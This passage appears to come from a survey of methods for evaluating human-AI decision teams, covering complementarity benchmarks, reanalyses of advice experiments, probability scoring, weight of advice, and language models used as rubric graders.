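Guo and colleagues use this estimate as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases with a clustering algorithm and find the better side to follow in each group. The ideal decision-maker could use the same groups and ignore everything else, so its payoff can't be lower than this. Very small groups would bring back the original problem, so the researchers form the groups on part of the data, test them on the rest, and choose a number of groups that gives a high payoff without a large difference in payoff between the two parts. In the example, treating all 100 scans as one group gives a benchmark of 60, and separating clear scans from blurry ones gives the correct 76.

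Guo and colleagues used the upper bound in their main results for the three experiments they reanalyzed. They repeated the analysis with the lower bound in an appendix and report that all their conclusions held.

### Three experiments reanalyzed

Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan (2019) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones with different amounts of help from an AI. They concluded that people became more accurate, and accepted the AI's answers more often, as the AI gave them more help. People did worst without the AI's answer and best when they saw it along with a statement of the AI's accuracy.

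Guo and colleagues found that the AI alone did better than people in every condition they examined. Someone who followed the AI only as often as the participants did would have scored lower than the AI, even with perfect choices about when to follow it. The best possible decision-maker's score was only slightly above the AI's, and because it was an upper bound, the true room for improvement was probably even smaller. They conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance. Its ranking of the displays measured how close people came to the AI's score, which they had almost no chance of beating.

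Guo and colleagues also compared people who saw the AI's accuracy with people who saw a heatmap, which shades the words that influenced the AI. Reliance loss did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation, but discrimination loss was lower with the accuracy figure. That figure is the same for every review, so it can't identify the AI's mistakes, but it could help people decide how confident they need to be before they override the AI. Both losses are shares of a very small possible gain, so small differences in accuracy can look large.

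The second reanalysis covers the law school questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people accept the AI's answers whether or not the answers were right. Guo and colleagues found that most of the participants' loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Participants also over-relied on the AI, as the original result suggests, following it more often than the ideal decision-maker in every condition, but this added very little to the loss. They achieved complementary performance but captured only a small part of the possible gain.

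A warning about the AI's mistakes might help if people lost most by trusting it too much, but a general warning would do little if they lost most by trusting it on the wrong questions. They would then need help telling which questions it gets right. The size of this second loss, the discrimination loss, is uncertain because the upper bound assumes someone who always knows which of two conflicting answers is right. That standard is fairer for logic questions than for loans, since the text of a logic question determines its answer, but few people could meet it. Discrimination was still the larger loss with the lower bound, so the ranking of the two losses is more trustworthy than their sizes.

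In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others made their own prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that the AI-alone baseline was slightly higher for the group that saw the AI's prediction from the start, so with similar accuracy, that group did worse relative to what was possible. They also report that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

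This result is the weakest of the three. The framework requires an unaided answer for each case, and people who saw the advice from the start didn't give one. The appendix also contradicts the main text, because it attributes the lower reliance loss to the group that saw the advice from the start.

Participants gave both a yes-or-no prediction and a probability of re-arrest, and Guo and colleagues conclude that people are better at giving probabilities. Part of the difference comes from the scoring rule, which gives 0.75 to anyone who always answers "50 percent" but an average of 0.5 to anyone who tosses a coin between yes and no. Comparing people who had the AI's advice with people who didn't is more informative. Those with advice scored higher on probabilities but about the same on yes-or-no predictions.

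The framework also assumes that a person adopts either her own answer or the AI's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't suit estimates such as house prices, where people often settle on a number in between. The assumption is also a limitation for multiple-choice questions, because the ideal decision-maker can't pick an answer that neither the person nor the AI gave. The benchmark is therefore the best performance possible when choosing between those two answers, and a team could in principle exceed it.

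### Did participants know what a mistake would cost?

Researchers who use a payoff benchmark assume that people were trying to maximize the payoff the researchers have in mind. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame participants for a loss only if the study gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know their options, the possible outcomes, how they will be scored, and enough about how the information on the screen relates to the outcome. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants this information in at least one condition.

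Their example is a person deciding whether to book a flight that may be delayed. If she books, she gains $0.50 when the flight leaves on time and loses $1 when it is delayed. If she doesn't book, she loses $0.50 when the flight is on time and gains $0.80 when it is delayed. With these payoffs, she should book only if the risk of delay is below about 36 percent. If every mistake cost the same, she should book whenever the risk is below 50 percent. Booking at a risk of 40 percent is therefore a mistake under the first set of payoffs but correct under the second. If she books at that risk and the researchers never told her the payoffs, they can't tell whether she misjudged the risk or had a different goal.

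Hullman and colleagues also recommend paying participants by the same rule researchers use to evaluate them. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, always copying the AI gave good accuracy, but not enough to earn the bonus. Participants who wanted the money therefore had a reason to risk overriding the AI more often, even if this lowered their expected accuracy.

When participants have enough information, Hullman and colleagues separate four sources of loss. A person may start with wrong beliefs about how common delays are, misread the display, give the new information too much or too little weight, or choose badly given what they now believe. Discrimination loss can combine several of these. Guo and colleagues note that it can also come from misjudging the AI's accuracy or one's own, two errors that would need different remedies.

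Outside the laboratory, decision-makers may have their own stakes in a decision. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes a judge who decides whether to release or jail a defendant. Each mistake harms society, but the judge also suffers personally if he releases someone against the algorithm's recommendation and that person then commits a crime. He might face an audit or public anger, or feel the failure more strongly.

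Suppose jailing a harmless defendant does society 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 3. The judge should release anyone whose risk is below 1 / (1 + 3) = 25 percent. If releasing a dangerous defendant against advice also does the judge 2 units of personal harm, his threshold in cases where the algorithm recommends jail falls to 1 / (1 + 3 + 2), or about 17 percent. In those cases, he will jail a defendant whose risk he correctly estimates at 20 percent.

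This judge follows the algorithm too often when his decisions are scored by society's payoffs. Society loses as a result, but better explanations or training wouldn't fix this because he hasn't misunderstood anything. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should recommend jail less often and make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Their mathematical model shows how such an incentive would distort decisions, but not how strong the incentive is for real judges.

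### Measuring the information that people don't use

The Northwestern group's later work asks what information people could have used but didn't. The group first set out the method in Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, developed it further and tested it in an experiment. The idea is that if people use a piece of information, it will show up in their decisions. To find out what a cue would add, researchers calculate

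value of the cue = best payoff from decisions and cue − best payoff from decisions alone.

"Best payoff" means what an ideal decision-maker could earn if it saw only those things and knew how they relate to the truth.

Suppose a person judges 100 videos, half of them fake, and gets 35 of the 50 fakes and 35 of the 50 genuine videos right. A flickering face appears in 20 of the fakes and in none of the genuine videos, and she misses 6 of those 20. An ideal decision-maker that saw only her answers would copy them and score 70. If it also knew which faces flickered, it would correct those 6 and score 76, so the cue is worth 6 points. If she had caught all 20, the cue would add nothing.

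The group applied this to a study by Matthew Groh and colleagues (2022) in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI was right about 65 percent of the time. Of seven video features, a flickering face could have added the most to people's unaided judgments and the least to the AI's. People missed less when they saw the AI's prediction, but they still used the flicker much less than the AI did.

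In the later analysis, the AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the information value available in the task. People's unaided judgments contained about 15 percent, and their judgments after seeing the AI's prediction contained about 30 percent. People therefore lost more than half of the value of a prediction they had seen. These shares measure how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the predictions or judgments, not how accurate they are. A person who was always wrong would score 100 percent, because an ideal decision-maker could reverse every answer.

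The measure also counts any cue that predicts the truth, whether or not an organization would want people to use it. One of the seven features was whether the video showed someone with dark skin. The analysis suggests that people's judgments already reflected this feature more than the AI's did. A researcher looking for unused information would need to decide beforehand which cues are legitimate.

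To test whether the measure could predict which AI would help people more, Guo and colleagues had 421 people each estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with one of two AIs. The AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 percent. One used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them, and the other used only features people could understand. By this measure, the first AI could improve on people's own estimates by 4.6 percentage points and the second by 2.0.

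One group of participants saw only the AI's prediction. A second group also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered it. A third group saw all of this, with highlights on the features that gave the AI information people lacked.

| Average reduction in error, in percentage points | AI with more new information | AI with less new information |
|---|---|---|
| All displays together | 6.24 | 5.96 |
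| With highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that an AI with more complementary information helps people more. Their measure identified such an AI, but people benefited from its extra information only when the display highlighted it. With the first AI, people reduced their errors by 5.96 points without an explanation and by 5.88 with an ordinary one. The averages imply that the second AI reduced errors by about 6.3 points in those two conditions, so it did at least as well as the first. The researchers had also built the advantage into the task by disguising two features, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

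The same paper partly addresses doubts about payoffs. When researchers don't know the right payoffs, they can repeat the calculation over many possible ones. If one AI adds more information under all of them, it is the better source however serious each kind of mistake is. If the ranking changes, they have to decide which mistakes matter more. This helps researchers choose between AIs, but not work out what a judge or doctor is trying to achieve.

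### What an explanation could add

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) apply the same reasoning to explanations. They prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the case details and the AI's answer. The software computes the explanation from those two things, so it can't contain anything new about the truth. An explanation can help only people who don't fully use that information.

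They recommend checking three values in order. The *theoretic value* is how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from using the case details instead of making the same choice every time. The *human-complementary value* is the part of that gain that people's own decisions don't already capture. The *behavioral value* is how much people actually improve when they see the explanation. If either of the first two is close to zero, there is little point in running the experiment.

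They use this method to reanalyze two of the earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, people working without explanations had captured little of the available information, so they had a lot of room to improve. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar example reviews raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so most of the benefit may have come from people accepting the AI's answers more often.

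For the beer and book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study, the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions hadn't already captured, with one exception for books. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted from a small pilot without explanations that the explanations wouldn't help.

They also disagree with Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. They think this is true only if explanations work by revealing the truth directly. A notice that the AI is unreliable on a certain kind of case could lead a doctor to rely on what she knows about the patient, even though it doesn't verify anything. The two claims differ less than they seem to, because Fok and Weld also accept that an explanation can help by exposing a serious flaw in the AI's reasoning.

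The benchmark can also be too low when a doctor knows something about her patient that the researchers didn't record, such as how ill the patient looks. Guo and colleagues therefore test whether adding people's unaided decisions to the recorded details improves an ideal decision-maker's payoff. If it does, people knew something that the data lacked, and the benchmark should include their decisions.

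### When more information makes decisions worse

An ideal decision-maker can ignore unhelpful information, so having more information never lowers its expected payoff, but it can lower a person's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of an AI's help as the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. When the penalty exceeds that value, people do worse with the AI than without it, even if its advice is informative.

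The mistake they study is *correlation neglect*, treating two opinions as independent when they share evidence. Suppose a blood test raises the probability of a disease from 50 to 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1), and an AI that has seen the same test also reports 80 percent. A physician who treats the AI's report as separate evidence will raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or 94 percent, although she has learned nothing new. If treatment is worthwhile only above 90 percent, she will treat patients who should not be treated.

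In their model, the best arrangement depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. When the overlap is small, people gain from the AI's help even if they combine the evidence badly. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, but a strong enough one improves them. When the overlap is large, people should decide alone until the AI is good enough to replace them. If the AI keeps improving and people keep double-counting the information they share with it, the AI alone eventually does best at every level of overlap. Amin and colleagues conclude that people could delay this point by learning to use the AI's advice better.

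## Scoring by cost, probability and size of error

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so weighting them by the harm they do can reverse the conclusion about how well a team performs. Suppose 10 of 100 patients are ill, missing an ill patient does 10 units of harm, and a false alarm does 1.

| | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4 | 6 | 90% | 46 |
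| Person alone | 3 | 12 | 85% | 42 |
| Team | 1 | 14 | 85% | 24 |

The team is no more accurate than the person and 5 points less accurate than the AI, but it has a much lower cost than either because it misses only one ill patient. The choice of measure also changes which member is better, since the AI is more accurate but the person's mistakes have a lower cost.

Whether the team does best depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss counts *k* times as much as a false alarm, the AI's errors total 4*k* + 6, the person's 3*k* + 12 and the team's *k* + 14. The team beats the person when *k* is above 1, and the AI when *k* is above 8/3 (about 2.7). A researcher who doesn't know the exact value of *k* can report these break-even points and let readers apply their own.

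### Scoring a probability

A doctor who thinks an illness is 55 percent likely and one who thinks it is 95 percent likely both answer "yes". To tell them apart, researchers can ask for a probability and score it. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, so a lower score is better. A doctor who says 80 percent scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the patient is ill and 0.8² = 0.64 if the patient is healthy.

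The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If the doctor believes 70 percent and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims certainty, it is 0.30, and if she says 50 percent, it is 0.25. The plain difference, without squaring, doesn't have this property. An honest 70 percent would then score 0.42 on average and a false claim of certainty 0.30, so she would get a better score by exaggerating.

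Probabilities also show changes that a yes-or-no answer hides. If an AI raises a doctor's estimate that a healthy patient is ill from 10 to 40 percent, her answer is still "no", but her Brier score worsens from 0.01 to 0.16.

### Why a better AI didn't help radiologists

The main early experiment in which people reported probabilities is a chest X-ray study that first appeared in 2023. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read the X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible finding, they set a slider to a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers took the average judgment of five chest specialists as the right answer. Some radiologists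 could win $120, and their chance of winning depended on their squared error.

One group of radiologists read different patients in each of the four conditions. A second group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. A third group read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

The AI was better than 78 percent of the radiologists at ranking patients by risk. It would give a random patient with a finding a higher probability than a random patient without it 85 percent of the time. An ideal combination of its probabilities and the radiologists' own would have reached 88 percent. With the AI, the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and its own shrank by 18 percent, but their average distance from the specialists' answer, about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, didn't change significantly. Clinical history, which the AI wasn't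 given, reduced that distance by 4 percent.

Radiologists' performance changed little on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. They did better with the AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also did better when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that a finding was absent.

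Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two errors. The first is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the estimated model, AI evidence that should have quadrupled the odds of a finding raised them by only about 40 percent. This error alone wastes information but can't make decisions worse, because the radiologist still adjusts in the right direction, but by too little.

The other error is the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe in theory. Radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray, and this can lead them to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a finding and the AI estimates a 30 percent probability for one patient. On its own, that estimate is evidence for the finding. But if the AI usually estimates 60 percent when an X-ray shows the shadow that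 worries the radiologist, an estimate of 30 percent is a reason to worry less. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists on average raised their own, whereas an ideal decision-maker would have lowered it.

The researchers paid radiologists based on squared error but measured performance mainly by absolute error, which favors exaggerated probabilities. A radiologist who rightly became less certain after an uncertain AI prediction could therefore score worse. This probably doesn't explain the harm, because the same pattern appeared in the radiologists' follow-up decisions, which would not suffer in the same way. The pattern also remained after the researchers corrected each radiologist's probabilities for overconfidence or underconfidence.

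Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, turned the same radiologists' probabilities into yes-or-no answers on 15 findings. Accuracy was 90.1 percent without the AI and 90.6 percent with it. He also used the probabilities to compare each radiologist's average confidence with her accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation. The evidence is modest, because the association was no longer statistically significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration and was borderline when he gave each radiologist equal weight.

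### Overrating oneself or underrating the AI

Two of the same economists ran a larger experiment on fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and reported their own. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance at $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities.

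People using the AI were right on 73.5 percent of statements and the AI alone on 73.3 percent. Two opposite effects again nearly cancelled out. When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62 percent of the time. When it gave a probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better by copying it.

The probability reports help explain why they didn't. People were wrong about 29 percent of the statements they called certainly false and 16 percent of those they called certainly true. Yes-or-no answers could show that people rejected good advice, but not whether they underrated the AI or overrated themselves. According to the researchers' model of the reports, people gave the AI about the right weight and their own information too much. Radiologists seem to have had the opposite problem, so teaching them how accurate the AI is might help them more than it would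 help the fact-checkers.

In a second stage, the researchers tested several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Nearly all the gain over the AI alone came from giving people the cases where the AI was unsure. Showing them the AI's probability on those cases added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, even the best division of work would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They didn't run a new experiment for this estimate, which assumes that people respond to a given probability the same way whichever model produces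 it.

People may respond differently when the AI gives only a label. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people how likely it was that the person in a photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's prediction that the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their answer. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, they moved toward the AI's prediction by an average of 7 percentage points. They moved most when the prediction contradicted a firm belief. When the prediction was "over 21", people who already put the probability above about 62 percent hardly changed their answer.

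The model that fits the radiologists predicts instead that people who are nearly certain should change their answers least, even when the AI contradicts them. Kovach and colleagues found that two other models predicted their participants' answers better. The explanation for the radiologists' mistakes may therefore not apply to software that only raises a flag.

### Measuring movement toward a number

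Many decisions end in a number, such as a price, a dose or a delivery date. To study how people use advice on such questions, psychologists have long used a *judge–advisor system*, in which one person makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final answer. As *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) points out, this is very similar to deciding with AI advice. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*, which *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer:

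weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

The weight of advice is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. If her first guess is 100, the advice is 140 and her final answer is 120, the weight is 20/40 = 0.5. If the truth is 120, her final answer is exactly right, even though her first guess and the advice were both off by 20. But if the truth is 140, the same weight leaves her off by 20 when the advice was correct. Because the weight measures only how much the advice influenced her, researchers also need to know the truth to tell whether that influence was good.

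Over many cases, the best weight depends on how large each side's errors are. If the errors are unrelated and neither side tends to guess too high or too low, it is

person's average squared error / (person's average squared error + AI's average squared error).

If the person is typically off by 20 and the AI by 10, and their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8, and the team will typically be off by 8.9. If she always moves halfway to the AI's estimate, the team will be off by 11.2, worse than the AI alone. If her errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's, the best weight on the AI's estimate rises to 1, and including her estimate can't reduce the team's error.

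The formula also works poorly when the first guess is close to the advice, and it divides by zero when they are equal. If the guess is 100, the advice 101 and the final answer 103, the weight is 3, although the person barely moved. In one analysis, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) handles this by dropping rounds with a gap of less than five units between the first guess and the advice, and by setting weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. Someone who moves from 100 to 90 after advice of 140 then gets a weight of 0 instead of −0.25, the same as someone who ignores the advice. In another analysis, the paper fits a single weight to all rounds, which counts each round in proportion to its squared gap, so a round with a gap of 50 counts 100 times as much as one with a gap of 5.

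Very different behavior can also produce the same average weight. The average is 0.5 if everyone moves halfway toward the advice, and also if half the people copy the advice and the other half ignore it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore separately reports how often people change their answer and how far they move when they do.

Comparing two AIs by weight of advice is risky too, because people tend to discount advice that is far from their own view. An AI whose mistakes differ from people's might therefore get a lower weight, even though its advice is more useful to them.

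### Beating both members on a single case

If a person first guesses 100 and the AI advises 140, a final answer of 120 is closer to the truth than either whenever the truth lies between 110 and 130. A team can therefore beat both its members on a single case. Someone who chooses between her own label and the AI's cannot do this, because her answer is at best as good as the better of the two labels. She can outperform both only over many cases, by choosing well between them, or by rejecting a label on which they agree. A compromise can also be worse than the AI's advice. If the truth is 150, the answer of 120 misses by 30 and the advice by only 10.

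In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested teams on how much stock to order in each period, a task with no single correct answer. They measured profit as the margin on every item sold minus the cost of storing unsold items. They then divided it by the profit from meeting all demand with nothing left over, so a perfect score is 1. They counted any overall loss as 0, so small and large losses get the same score.

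In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played up to three games based on real clothing sales, with a different arrangement in each.

| Who sets the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering algorithm | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model that sees the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
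| Person who sees both recommendations and the model's reasoning | 0.534 |

Taking the better of the person and the language model in each game gives a baseline of 0.484. People with the model's advice beat this by a statistically significant 0.050, or about 10 percent. But the "person alone" also had the algorithm's recommendation, so the result shows the value of adding a language model to an existing tool. No group in the experiment worked without software.

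People contributed partly by noticing when something had gone wrong. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as on their way and so ordered too little. The language model sometimes failed to account for the missing orders too, and participants ordered more than it recommended.

The gain could still come from weak players copying the model and strong players ignoring it. Nobody played the same game twice, so Baek and colleagues compared groups to estimate the average gain over each person's better baseline. They estimated 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022 in the three games, and only the first is statistically significant. The mean of the three is about 0.02, less than half the gain in the population test.

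They also calculated the smallest share of people who must have gained from the model's help. Suppose the better baseline is 0.5 or less for 70 percent of people, but only 30 percent of teams score 0.5 or less. Then at least 40 percent of people must have beaten their own better baseline, though we can't tell which ones. In the three games, this minimum was 61, 30 and 36 percent. The 61 percent figure is fairly convincing. The other two are less so, because the method uses the largest gap between two groups of only about 20 people, and chance alone usually produces some gap.

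### Who sets the costs

Participants in the inventory game could see the profit margin and the storage cost on the screen. Hospitals rarely state how bad a missed illness is compared with a false alarm, so doctors use their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists weighed the two errors by comparing their probability estimates with their recommendations. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss.

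If a miss has a weight of 2, as the radiologists judged, the team in the opening example no longer beats the AI. The AI's weighted errors total 14, the team's 16 and the person's 18. A researcher who gave a miss a weight of 10 would report complementary performance for the same decisions.

The radiologist's ratio of 2 to 1 implies recommending follow-up once the probability of illness reaches 1/3, while the researcher's ratio of 10 to 1 implies a threshold of 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the radiologist puts the risk at 20 percent and recommends nothing, she is consistent by her own standard but wrong by the researcher's. As in the flight-booking example of Hullman and colleagues, her yes-or-no answer alone would not show whether she had misjudged the risk, but her probability shows that she weighed the mistakes differently from the researcher.

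An AI can also fail to act on the costs it receives. In simulations without people, Baek and colleagues varied the profit margin from one to 19 times the storage cost. A higher margin makes it sensible to keep more stock. As the margin rose, the share of periods that ended with stock left over rose from 47 to 60 percent under the standard algorithm, but only from 74 to 76 percent under the language model working alone, although the model's instructions included both the margin and the storage cost.

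The AI can supply probabilities and the doctor can apply the costs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) takes the radiology experiment as evidence that this division of work often fails, perhaps because working with probabilities takes effort and busy people use rules of thumb instead. Developers could build the costs into the recommendation, but doctors would then need to know which costs they used. If software flags every patient whose risk is above 9 percent, a doctor who takes a flag to mean "probably ill" will overestimate the risk for most of the patients near that threshold.

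## Grading open-ended work done with language models

Advice from a language model is often harder to score than a diagnosis, a probability or a price, which gives researchers one answer to compare with the truth. Suppose a doctor asks a model how to treat a patient and gets a plan with ten recommendations, eight right and two wrong. She asks a few more questions and then writes her own plan. It keeps six of the right recommendations and one of the wrong ones, mostly reworded, and adds two of her own. Researchers can't classify the advice as a whole as right or wrong, or her decision as following or overriding it.

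When a clinician writes a plan with a model's help, a researcher could score each of the model's recommendations separately and report, for example, that she adopted 75 percent of the right advice and 50 percent of the wrong advice. But these shares count a wrong dose the same as a wrong date for the next appointment, and they leave out anything important that the model failed to mention. To find out what she would have written without the model, the researcher would have to have her write the whole plan twice, once with the model and once without it.

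The advice also depends on what the person asks. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, gave 148 teams of three students 40 minutes to design a product. Some teams could use a language model only in the first 15 minutes, while they collected ideas, some only in the next 15, while they selected and developed ideas, and the rest throughout or not at all. In the selection stage, teams that were new to the model spent 29 percent of their requests asking for new ideas, compared with 11 percent for teams that had used it from the start. Both groups had the same model with the same instructions, but they got different advice because they made different requests.

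To measure what teams adopted, the researchers split the model's responses into 8,603 pieces and looked for similar text in each team's submission. Early-access teams used 14.6 percent of the pieces and late-access teams 23.7 percent. This reasonably measures how much of the model's output people used, but not whether they chose well. Submissions that contained more of the model's text didn't get detectably lower ratings than others in the same condition.

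### How a rubric turns a document into a score

Researchers usually grade open-ended work with a *rubric*, a list of things that good work should contain or do, with points for each. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) used one in an experiment at the clothing retailer Gap Inc., where pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their department. A plan could earn up to 22 points: 6 for the opportunities it identified, 6 for the risks, 5 for the quality of its action plan and 5 for strategic insight.

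Adding up the points already involves a judgment about value. A plan with 6 points for risks and 1 for insight gets the same total as a plan with 2 for risks and 5 for insight, though a company that mainly wanted new ideas would prefer the second.

The graders should work *blind*, which means that they don't know which experimental condition a document came from. At least two of them should grade the same documents independently, so that the researcher can check how well they agree. A common measure of agreement is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the documents, as opposed to differences between graders:

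ICC = variance between documents / (variance between documents + variance from graders).

If the documents' quality has a variance of 9 and one grader's errors add another 9, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 9/18 = 0.5. Averaging the scores of four graders with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to 9/4 = 2.25, and the ICC of the average rises to 9/11.25 = 0.8.

Random disagreement between graders makes an experiment less precise but doesn't favor either side. With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5, a researcher needs about twice as many documents to detect the same difference as with perfect graders. An error that all the graders share is more dangerous. If they are all impressed by long documents, they can agree almost perfectly and still score the worse document higher.

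### Language models as judges

Grading hundreds of documents by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have a language model grade them with the rubric. Both experiments compared model graders with human graders.

| | Document quality (Gap Inc.) | Team creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Eight trained raters in pairs, on 96 documents | Four industry and academic experts, on every proposal |
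| Agreement among people | ICC 0.47 | ICC 0.44 for the average of all four |
| Model judge | GPT-4o-mini, median of three gradings | Panel of ten frontier models |
| Agreement between model and people | ICC 0.56 | Correlation of 0.61 between team scores |

In the Gap experiment, the model agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Farach and colleagues take this as a sign that the rubric was ambiguous and that the model was not the main problem. They also graded 176 documents with a larger model, GPT-4o, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.92. Two models from the same company may share biases, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The models sometimes reported totals that didn't match the points they had given, so the researchers added up the points themselves.

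The model's scores were much higher than the human graders', by an average of 4.9 points. If the model inflates every score equally, the difference between two groups stays the same. The researchers found no significant difference in inflation between the two conditions, but with only 48 human-graded documents for each task, they could have missed a moderate one.

Generous grading also hides any differences in quality among documents that get full marks. In a second task, each employee wrote a response to three concerns about AI at the company. The model gave 68 percent of these documents 20 out of 20. Its average score was 17.3, compared with 11.8 from the human graders.

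Differences in length also made the scores hard to interpret. In the first task, half the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to discuss the plan in a video call and then have Microsoft's Copilot assistant write a first draft from the transcript. The pairs that worked freely averaged 15.6 points and 740 words, and those with the protocol averaged 10.7 points and 454 words. Across all plans, longer ones tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.65). Adjusting for length reduced the gap between the groups from 5.0 to 3.3 points. If padding raised the scores, the smaller figure is fairer. But describing more opportunities and risks also takes more words, and in that case the adjustment removes part of a real difference.

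The averages also leave out the pairs that produced no document, which were 26 of the 97 with the protocol and four of the 97 without it. Counting each missing plan as zero would widen the gap to about 7.2 points. Some of the gap may be due to the time of day instead of the protocol, because all the pairs without the protocol worked in the morning and all those with it worked in the afternoon. Everyone had Copilot, so the experiment compares ways of using AI and can't show whether AI helped.

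### When the judges agree overall but miss the result

The team-creativity experiment shows a more serious problem with model judges: they can miss a difference that experts find. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experts gave early-access teams an average of 4.88, late-access teams 4.52 and teams without AI 4.39. The advantage of early over late access was about 0.6 standard deviations on the experts' scores, but −0.08 on the model panel's scores, which is indistinguishable from zero.

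This can happen despite a correlation of 0.61 because the correlation covers all the differences between teams, and human and model ratings agreed on some of those. Both were higher for teams with AI than for teams without it, but they disagreed about early and late access, the comparison the researchers cared about. A researcher using a model judge should therefore check it against human ratings on the comparison being studied, as well as on a general sample of documents.

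Huang and colleagues could explain only part of the disagreement between experts and models. Late-access teams submitted more proposals, and the experts lowered a team's rating by 0.18 points for each extra proposal, while the models lowered it by only 0.06. Adjusting for the number of proposals removed about a sixth of the gap between experts and models. Adjusting for text quality and the share of AI-written text as well removed about 30 percent in total. The rest of the gap remained because the models' ratings didn't reflect the lower originality and fit that the experts saw in the late-access proposals.

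The experts are also an imperfect standard. Their ICC of 0.44 is for the average of four people's grades, which implies about 0.16 for a single expert. Some of this disagreement is harmless because it comes from differences in strictness, and every expert graded every team. The advantage of early access also remained when the researchers dropped any one of the four experts. That advantage is therefore better supported than the low agreement suggests, although it still depends on four people's idea of creativity.

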